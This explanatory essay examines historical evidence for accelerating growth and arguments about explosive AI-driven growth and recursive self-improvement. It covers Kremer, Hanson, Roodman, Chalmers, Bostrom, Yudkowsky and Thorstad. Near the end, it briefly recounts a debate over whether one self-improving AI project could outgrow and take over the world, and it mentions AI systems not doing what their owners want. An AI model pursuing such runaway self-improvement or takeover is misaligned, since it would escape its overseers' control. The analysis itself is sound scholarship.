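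Koppl and colleagues argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere, and that historians don't need a special cause such as Protestantism or English institutions to explain it. World GDP per person stayed between about $450 and $700 (in 1990 dollars) for centuries, then passed $7,600 by 2008. Their model can reproduce the rise in total output, but the fit is weak evidence for the mechanism because they chose the parameters to match the data and took population from historical records, and because many other equations also have a flat stretch followed by an upturn.

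In the equation, every new good also improves the whole economy, so a thousand useful goods are worth far more than a hundred. That is the main reason the equation explodes and Jones's model may not. The equation also fits the long upturn better than it fits about the past century, when GDP per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate. Koppl and colleagues decline to predict a singularity, and recall a 1960 calculation that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

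### One technology after another

Ray Kurzweil proposed the "law of accelerating returns" in 1999 and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. Kurzweil argues that each technology's performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near a limit, and that a new technology then takes over and starts its own S-curve. In computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, computing speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

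Successive S-curves can add up to almost any overall pattern. If each technology improves performance a hundredfold over 20 years before its successor takes over, performance grows by an average of 26% a year. If each takes longer than the one before to deliver the same gain, growth slows, even though a successor always appears. For growth to accelerate, each successor must arrive sooner or bring a larger gain than the last.

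Kurzweil expects them sooner because people use each generation of technology to build the next, as when engineers design chips on computers. This feedback is real, but chip companies also needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going. As Paul Allen and Mark Greaves objected, such regularities aren't physical laws.

Computing is also the most favourable example he could have chosen. In air travel, jets replaced slower propeller planes, but no faster, affordable successor has replaced jets. Even in computing, doubling times haven't kept shrinking. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that the speed of graphics processors per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Chips specialised for AI gained more by using less precise arithmetic, but engineers can't keep reducing the number of digits indefinitely.

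Kurzweil's most famous forecast is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This follows from a rate that doubles every decade. If the rate means the amount of technology added each year, that is only ordinary exponential growth of about 7% a year. Growth becomes superexponential only if the percentage growth rate also rises, as Kurzweil says it does.

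### How much room physics leaves

A technology's growth can look exponential halfway up an S-curve if you don't know how high the ceiling is. On the standard S-shaped curve, growth at a tenth of the ceiling is only 10% slower than it would be with no ceiling. We can use physics to work out the ceiling's height.

The nearest limit to progress in computing is how energy-efficient today's kind of silicon chip can become. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time, which leaves fewer than eight doublings. Those would take about 19 years at one doubling every two and a half years, but less than eight years at Kurzweil's rate of one a year. The faster progress is, the sooner engineers will need a successor to these chips.

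More fundamental limits are much higher. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, though a computer that avoids erasing information could in theory use less. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. That is some 10^35 times the speed of a leading AI chip, or more than 110 further doublings, but nobody knows how to build a computer anywhere near that fast.

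Physical limits therefore rule out infinite computing power but not an enormous increase. They also don't show whether a workable successor to silicon will arrive on time, and Kurzweil's law depends on that. A delay would not necessarily end progress. Sunehag points out that new ways of organising work or using accumulated knowledge can start another period of acceleration after gains from an earlier method have shrunk.

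### Counting great events

Kurzweil also supports his law with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis the time until the next one, both on scales where each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. When critics accused him of choosing convenient events, he plotted fifteen lists by other people, and the result looked much the same.

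Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had assembled these lists, drew the opposite conclusion. In a 2002 paper that used thirteen of them, he assumed that all the milestones were equally important and treated a shorter gap between them as a faster rise in complexity. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, which put the present at the point of fastest change, with a slowdown to follow. His fit also implied that the universe was about halfway through its life, though the gaps between a few dozen events are weak evidence for that.

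In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, took about 7,200 innovations from a reference book, The History of Science and Technology, and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to seven innovations per billion people per year, about the same as in 1600. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

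This result depends heavily on dividing by population. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per person would mean about 4 innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Innovations per person may help measure how inventive people are, but the speed of technological change depends on the total. Patents per person have also passed their earlier peak. By Jones's figures, American inventors received about 400 patents per million people in 1915, fewer than 200 in 1985 and nearly 570 in 2019.

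Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list was arbitrary, an objection that applies equally to his own charts. The futurist John Smart argued that people overlook many recent innovations because they happen inside machines. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested measuring capabilities such as transport speed or the cost of computing, only some of which have grown exponentially. Measuring capabilities is better than counting inventions, because a count gives the telephone and a new kind of telephone equal weight unless somebody chooses to weight them differently.

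Forgetting older inventions can make a steady rate of invention look like acceleration. Suppose that ten important inventions appear every year, and that the chance of a historian listing one is inversely proportional to its age. The historian would list a tenth of the inventions from ten years ago but only a thousandth of those from a thousand years ago.

| Years before the present | Inventions that appeared | Inventions listed | Average gap between those listed |
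|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 100 | 7 | 1.4 years |
| 100 to 200 | 1,000 | 7 | 14 years |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 140 years |

These gaps would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even though the true rate of invention never changed. The gaps also shrink towards zero at the date the historian writes the list, so a historian in 1500 with the same habits would have found a singularity around 1500. Using fifteen historians doesn't help if they all remember recent events better. A stronger test would compare lists from different centuries to see whether the apparent acceleration moves with the date of writing.

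Counting the innovations listed in an encyclopaedia can make inventiveness appear to decline when it hasn't. The world's population more than quadrupled between the 1870s and 2000. If an encyclopaedia gave every decade the same number of entries, listed innovations per person would fall by more than three-quarters over that period, even if people had become more inventive. Editors may also leave out recent inventions whose importance isn't clear yet.

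*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) guards against that last problem by ending its data in 1999. It used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia and found that innovations per person had risen greatly over the long run. In the United States they rose for more than two centuries, including after both of the dates when Huebner placed a peak. In Britain, however, they have stagnated since the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War, so someone who looked only at Europe could reasonably have agreed with Huebner.

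Wikipedia's editors also remember recent inventions better than old ones, so we can't tell from this list how fast invention accelerated. We can't tell from a study of American patents by Santa Fe Institute researchers either. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes the study as showing that fundamental innovation levelled off around 1870, but if combination drives progress, inventors can keep speeding up without many fundamentally new components.

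### When combination outruns fishing-out

Weitzman's model of paired ideas shows how quickly good combinations can become scarce before growth stops accelerating. The first case assumes that inventors can test every new pair. When the number of ideas doubles, each idea has twice as many possible partners. If the share of pairs that work falls by less than half, each idea has more useful partners, and the percentage growth rate rises. If the share falls by exactly half, growth is exponential. If it falls by more than half, fishing-out outweighs the gain in partners, and the percentage growth rate falls.

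The condition is stricter once testing limits invention. If a constant share of tests succeeds, the number of tests a year must more than double each time the number of ideas doubles for the growth rate to rise. If that share halves with each doubling of ideas, the number of tests must more than quadruple. Inventors can meet this condition with more researchers or money, by making each test cheaper, or by choosing better candidates so that more tests succeed. More parts alone aren't enough, because they add combinations when there are already too many to test.

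In Jones's model, only the best recipe counts. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady rate, progress accelerates only if very good recipes are more common than they would be under a normal or exponential distribution. Nobody has measured the distribution of recipe quality directly, but Bloom and colleagues' mostly positive estimates of β indicate that the gains from combining technologies didn't generally outweigh fishing-out in the fields they studied, although they nearly did in computer chips.

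Progress can still accelerate when β is positive if research effort rises fast enough. Sunehag gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of inventions that let more people work in parallel and build on one another's results. Advances can then come sooner even though each takes more work.

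## What the long record of economic growth can and cannot settle

For most of history, research effort rose mainly because the population grew. The strongest historical case for acceleration rests on a feedback between population and technology, in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming feed more people.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this feedback into a model with three assumptions:

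1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
3. Population grows until income falls back to the level at which families just replace themselves, as Thomas Malthus had argued.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. If a population of 10 million grows by 0.01% a year, one of 100 million grows by 0.1% and one of a billion by 1%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

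The simplest version of Kremer's model leaves out the fishing-out effect, but growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. If land contributes a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The extra people speed up technical progress by about 3λ%, while fishing out slows it by β%, so the growth rate rises if λ/β is above one-third. If people also accumulate more tools and animals as their numbers grow, land's share could be nearer a tenth, and λ/β would need to exceed only 0.1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern American economy, about 0.3, lies between these thresholds. A return to research as low as today's could therefore have been enough for growth to accelerate when each 1% improvement in technology supported several per cent more people.

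### A curve that reaches infinity in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had fitted such a curve in 1960. Using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, they found that population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until a fixed date, with a typical error of about 7%. The best-fitting date was Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

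Kremer presumes they were joking about population reaching infinity, but their curve fit world population well for decades. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in Science called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the curve only in the early 1990s. By the start of 2026, the curve gave about 205 billion people, while the actual number was about 8.3 billion.

The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, about 25 years before the total population fell below the predicted curve. A forecaster who compared only the total with the prediction would have thought the pattern still held long after it had broken.

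### Regions cut off by the sea

Something else could have sped up both population growth and invention, so a rising curve doesn't prove that population causes invention. Kremer looked for a better test in regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World. If every region started with similar technology and population density, larger regions had more potential inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

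By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and spear-thrower. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer also chose a value for the productivity of inventors that matched the Old World, and used it to calculate how densely populated each region should have been.

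| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² in about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The chance of four regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included as a fifth. But the regions also differed in climate and in the wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and the prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The test is reasonable evidence that isolated groups invent more when they are larger, but it can't establish how much more, or whether invention sped up smoothly.

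The theory doesn't predict that populous countries will be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented elsewhere.

### A few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into periods of steady growth. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential "modes", each of which eventually overtook the one before.

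| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern repeats | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 140 to 250 times |

He didn't claim to know how an economy could double every two weeks, and he allowed that physical limits might prevent it. But he argued that farmers would have found industrial growth equally fantastic. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog, repeats the forecast more loosely: within a century or so, the economy should switch to doubling every month or faster, and the switch should take no more than five years.

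The forecast depends heavily on how Hanson models the change from one mode to the next. In an alternative version of his model, output doubles every 15 years in the industrial mode and could double every 18 days or so to every four years in the next. When Hanson fitted both versions to data from before 1900, the alternative version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, while the three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

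The estimated industrial doubling time of 6.3 years has also matched later growth poorly. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributed the gap to a transition to industry that was only half complete. The next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Without a reliable figure for the current mode, multiplying its speed by 140 or 250 can't produce a precise forecast for the next mode.

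### One curve with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single curve but added random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, that carry forward into later growth. Roodman estimated that, in this model, the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

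The fitted model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. It put the probability that output would never become infinite at about 1 in 10^69, but that figure is conditional on the model being right, and the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each observation and then calculating how likely that observation was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, and all four since 1990 were unusually low. A model with independent random shocks shouldn't miss in the same direction so many times in a row. The curve passes close to most of the data, but it underestimates how suddenly industrial growth took off and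 overestimates output since 1990.

The gap between actual growth and a smooth curve with Roodman's end date is still widening. The curve implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3% a year.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He thinks the model reveals an instability that could take the economy up or down. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, simulated output exploded and then collapsed.

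### Why the acceleration stopped

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the time of Christ. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and each one since has taken about 20 years.

The feedback weakened because richer people had fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, population can't keep up once technology improves quickly, so income per person rises. Above some level of income, birth rates fall and population growth slows. Each advance still raises output, but families use the gain to live better instead of raising more children who could become inventors. Tamay Besiroglu makes the same point in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, describing people as an input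 that societies stopped multiplying.

Since then, growth at the technological frontier has been fairly steady, as the United States shows. Roodman puts growth in American income per person at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and since the late nineteenth century it has been close to 2%. It stayed near that rate while factories switched from steam to electric motors, offices adopted computers and the number of researchers multiplied.

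A sceptic can take this steadiness as a reason to doubt that any technology will change the growth rate. Electricity and computers transformed whole industries, and people at the time could easily have predicted explosive growth. If neither changed the growth rate by even one percentage point for long, AI would have to be very different from both to do so.

In another reading, based on Jones's equation, growth was steady only because research effort kept rising. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β, the growth of technology would have halved in about 20 years if the number of American researchers had stayed constant. If machines can add to research effort much faster than births and universities did, growth could speed up. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the same equation accounts for both steady growth since 1880 and superexponential growth whenever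 more output leads to more people.

The second reading explains more, because one mechanism covers both the old acceleration and its end. But it relies on a coincidence to explain why American income per person kept growing at much the same rate while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Jones argues that a rising share of people went into research and stayed longer in education, which happened to make up for slower population growth. Neither trend can continue forever. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the last two centuries were a temporary departure from a longer pattern, but he doesn't know whether faster or slower growth comes next.

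### How good are the ancient figures?

Censuses exist for parts of ancient China and Rome, but for earlier dates, such as 4000 BC, historians rely on archaeology and comparisons with modern foragers. Kremer reprints several population estimates, which disagree most for the periods on which the argument most depends.

| Date | McEvedy and Jones | Deevey | Durand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 86.5 million | – |
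| AD 1 | 170 million | 133 million | 300 million |
| 1000 | 265 million | – | 310 million |
| 1750 | 720 million | 728 million | 770 million |

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's figures put population growth at 0.08% a year between 4000 BC and AD 1, while Edward Deevey's put it at 0.01%. For the next thousand years, McEvedy and Jones's growth rate is 13 times John Durand's. Errors this large can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't, or hide an acceleration that did occur.

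Estimates of world output before about 1800 largely reflect population estimates, so they don't provide a separate check. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. DeLong (1998) built his series on the population figures Kremer used, and Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled in missing output figures from population growth.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel based a 2020 critique on these doubts, and Roodman replied at length in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Garfinkel disputed the claim that growth had been roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. He argued that Kremer's main statistical result shows only that population growth has risen, which everyone already knew. He also gathered radiocarbon evidence that farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions,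 as industry did later; a smooth curve can fit such accelerations without explaining them.

Kremer's own table supports this criticism. Between 4000 BC and AD 800, population rose from 7 million to 220 million. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have risen about 31-fold. Instead, it was no higher in the sixth century AD than in the fourth millennium BC, and it averaged 0.07% a year over the whole period. Kremer's straight line appears to fit very well mainly because recent populations and growth rates are so much larger than ancient ones that they dominate the calculation.

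World economic growth can also accelerate when no region's growth does. Suppose a tenth of the world economy grows by 2% a year and the rest by 0.1%. Total growth is about 0.3% at first, 0.9% after a century and 1.7% after two centuries, because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the economy. Anyone who saw only the total could mistake the spread of one economic revolution for a general law of accelerating growth.

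Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, but the growth rate doesn't have to be proportional to output for a curve to reach infinity, he pointed out. It can be proportional to any positive power of output. He also asked critics to specify a statistical model, because almost any curve seems to fit if they don't say how large and how independent its errors should be. On the other side, McEvedy and Jones's figures do show population growth rising to about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1750, before most of the world had any industry. New crops from the Americas may explain part of that rise.

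Showing that growth came in jumps wouldn't rule out another jump. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if there have been several of Hanson's modes, the next question is whether a faster one is possible. Garfinkel favours a less tidy alternative, in which growth within each era followed no simple pattern but stayed under a rough ceiling. That account makes past growth the hardest to extrapolate, and given the quality of the data, there is little reason to reject it.

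### If machines joined the workforce

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply this theory to AI. It defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. Its main argument is that AI systems able to do people's jobs would restore the old feedback, except that output would pay for more machines instead of more children.

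For growth to accelerate, output must rise more than proportionally when investors multiply everything they can, including technology, a condition similar to the one in Kremer's farming economy. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32 for λ/β, taken from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, growth accelerates if doubling every machine and AI worker raises output by more than about 60%. Inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land, could keep the increase below that.

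They also argue that growth could become explosive even if technology stopped improving. On their assumptions, hardware that can match the calculations of a human brain costs about $15,000. If software could use it as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that saved about a fifth of its income, which is a common rate, could build enough AI workers to grow by 30% a year. Most of this result depends on the assumption that software could be that efficient.

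The review examines nine objections. Governments could restrict AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would require lasting cooperation among countries with strong reasons to go ahead with it. Shortages of land or energy, or slow construction, could limit output. People may prefer teachers or judges to be human, developers may fail to make AI systems do what their owners want, and automation may take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu say critics rarely calculate how much growth these obstacles would still allow, and they conclude that none is decisive.

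Asking for numbers is fair, but an obstacle can be large even if no one has measured it. Several modest obstacles could also combine to prevent growth of 30% even if no single one could. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are applying growth models to conditions in which no one has tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also cite Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague, who in 2021 estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

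The historical part of Erdil and Besiroglu's case is weaker than the theoretical part. They credit the theory with explaining why growth accelerated early on, why the acceleration ended, and why long-run growth has never been much faster than population growth. Economists already knew all three facts when they developed the theory. Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the rival view that laws and institutions were more fundamental, in which case adding workers would do less for growth.

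### What past growth can't identify

History would be far more useful if it provided a reliable value for λ/β that forecasters could carry over to AI. The ratio test works only when technology grows at a steady rate. When growth is accelerating, rising effort must be outpacing rising difficulty, and

percentage change in the growth rate = λ × growth of effort − β × growth of technology

Suppose effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1%, and the growth rate of technology rises by 1% a year. These figures fit a λ of 1 and a β of 3, which give a λ/β of 0.33. They fit a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1 equally well, which give a ratio of 0.5. They also fit a λ of 0.25 and a β of 0, which means no fishing out. Even a perfect record of an accelerating period with constant rates like these would therefore leave the ratio unknown without a separate measurement of λ, and nobody has a count of ancient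 researchers. The usable estimates therefore come from the past century or so, when the feedback that matters for a singularity was largely absent.

The old feedback was also slow. A new researcher took about twenty years to raise and train, and even the fastest-growing populations rarely grew by more than 3% or 4% a year. No past society could copy a trained researcher in a day, so the historical record can't show how fast progress would be if one could. It also can't show which obstacles would appear first, because no society grew fast enough to meet them. These gaps in the evidence don't support either the case for a singularity or the case against it.

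Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* draws a modest conclusion, which it calls an "ignorance perspective". Growth has sped up greatly before for reasons that people still dispute, so it would be a mistake to rule out another acceleration. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is 2% or 50%.

### Which past events resemble AI?

To get a narrower answer, a forecaster has to choose which past events AI resembles. If AI is like electricity and computers, income in rich countries will keep growing by about 2% a year. If it is like the arrival of farming or industry, growth could become a hundred times faster.

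Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this choice in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought forecasters should rely on categories already tested against data. In past changes of growth mode, innovations leaked out and people traded, so the gains spread. He expected AI to speed up growth across a large part of the economy, without one small group taking over.

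Yudkowsky replied that economic data came from people whose brains had barely changed in thousands of years. An AI that redesigned its own mind would remove that constant, so past trends might not continue. He preferred to compare such a redesign with the evolution of human intelligence, when a fairly small biological difference let one species do things no other could.

Hanson's comparison is quantitative, but its numbers come from only two or three transitions. Yudkowsky's is closer to the mechanism in dispute, but it is a single case, and we have no measure of research effort or its returns for natural selection. Which comparison is better depends on whether AI systems can improve the abilities used in research, and how much each improvement would speed up the next. More data on past growth, such as medieval harvests, wouldn't settle either question.

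The historical evidence bears on the main claims as follows.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth can't speed up greatly | Refuted | World population growth rose from under 0.001% a year before farming to 2.1% in 1968 |
| An acceleration that has lasted for centuries will continue | Refuted | World population fell far below von Foerster's curve |
| Every very important invention raises the growth rate permanently | Refuted | American growth since electrification |
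| Larger groups invent more when they can't learn from others | Supported, but not conclusively | Kremer's isolated regions |
| Growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find | Supported by theory and consistent with the record | Extra people could outweigh extra difficulty |
| Growth accelerated smoothly and not in a few jumps | Open | Ancient estimates are too poor, though industrial growth looks like a jump |
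| AI would restart the acceleration | Open | No earlier period had researchers that anyone could copy |
| A singularity will arrive by a particular date | Open | Forecasts depend on the curve and on the past events chosen for comparison |

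## How much improvement greater intelligence buys

AI systems can speed up their own improvement only if a gain in ability leads to a comparable gain in the design of the next system. I. J. Good assumed that it does. Later writers disagreed about this, and much of their disagreement comes from how they measure ability.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises:

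1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades, but he allows centuries for the first premise. He says a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such systems could stop the sequence, and he considers lack of motivation the most likely obstacle.

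The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first system. But if each gain is half the previous one, starting at 10%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

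Returns can also diminish without creating a ceiling. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence can rise without limit. But it would take about 620 generations to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any capacity that helps produce more of itself, such as programming ability, provided it correlates with other abilities people care about. He concedes that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as its logarithm. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitions, but few people have an intuition about whether one system is 10% or 100% more intelligent than another.

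### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In his book Superintelligence (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposes that a constant effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling then takes the same effort but adds twice as many units as the last, so recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence.

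He then lets the system contribute to its own design in proportion to its ability. From the point where it supplies half of the effort, its ability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

In Jones's equation, falling recalcitrance means only that β is zero, so constant effort produces constant percentage growth. Bostrom based this assumption on the history of computing, where effort wasn't constant. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips give a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. With that value, if the system supplies all the design effort, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, compared with 50% when β is zero. Ability still becomes infinite in finite time, but a little later.

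### The evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron produces more than one further neutron on average and dies out if it produces fewer. In the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. The equivalent number for AI is the return on using improvements in thinking to make further improvements, and Yudkowsky sets out the case for different values.

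The case for a "fizzle" starts from the observation that many computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI's gain is the logarithm of the work it does, so that 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. If the AI adds those 3 units to its work, its next gain is the logarithm of 1,003, or about 3.001, which means reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

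Yudkowsky argues against this from human ancestry. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. Fossils suggest each step took very roughly two million years and added something like 450 cubic centimetres of brain, yet only Homo sapiens went on to develop science. He admits this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified.

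The fossil record is some evidence that better brains didn't become drastically harder to produce, at least up to the human level. It can't show what happens when a designer improves itself, because natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains as the brains improve. The steps that are hard for engineers may also differ from those that were hard for natural selection. And whether the later step was the larger one depends on the scale, since it added about as much brain volume as the earlier step but a smaller percentage.

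### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes how fast it would grow from there. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as a sustained period of accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to doubt it:

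1. It is an extraordinary claim. He means that it starts with a low probability, so its supporters need strong evidence and not just a few suggestive considerations.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers would face the same problem, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the subject and not in who studies it.
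3. A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole runs only ten times as fast.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

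The low starting probability is reasonable for the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, since even a doubling every two years would be too slow for most models of an explosion. But the same burden of proof doesn't apply to more modest claims, such as AI research speeding itself up for a few years before it levels off. Thorstad himself sets aside weaker economic versions of the hypothesis, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration. A forecaster also can't use a burden of proof to decide whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

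His fifth reason has the most direct evidence. Thorstad cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and explain what that means.

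These figures weaken any forecast that relies on hardware alone. They are less relevant to better algorithms, which can improve performance with no extra computing power.

### Turing and an average person

Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis beyond a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that their design capacities differed relatively little, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

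Thorstad replies that Turing's case is one moment in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so a high return then is compatible with low returns later. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the gap in design ability was small. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, which a chain of self-improving systems requires.

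This refutes the Turing example but not the thesis. The comparison could not have produced a number anyway, because it sets a computer against nothing of importance, which amounts to dividing by zero.

Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement. Thorstad argues that history doesn't support Bostrom's view that recalcitrance falls, since it took an 18-fold increase in research effort to keep Moore's law going. He is right that Bostrom's assumption of constant effort was false. But the effort needed to add each transistor, which fits Bostrom's definition, fell enormously. Effort rose only when measured per percentage gain, and with a β of 0.2 it rose too slowly to prevent an explosion in Bostrom's model. Thorstad's objection to the model therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

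### Objections from Walsh and Chollet

A system can get better at a task without getting better at learning, which is the computer scientist Toby Walsh's main objection to the singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) observes that deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning. People had to make those improvements using their own intelligence.

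The distinction is sound, but the example is dated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Unlike speech recognition, programming ability helps a system write training software. Writing code is not the same as discovering a better learning algorithm, however, so part of Walsh's objection still holds.

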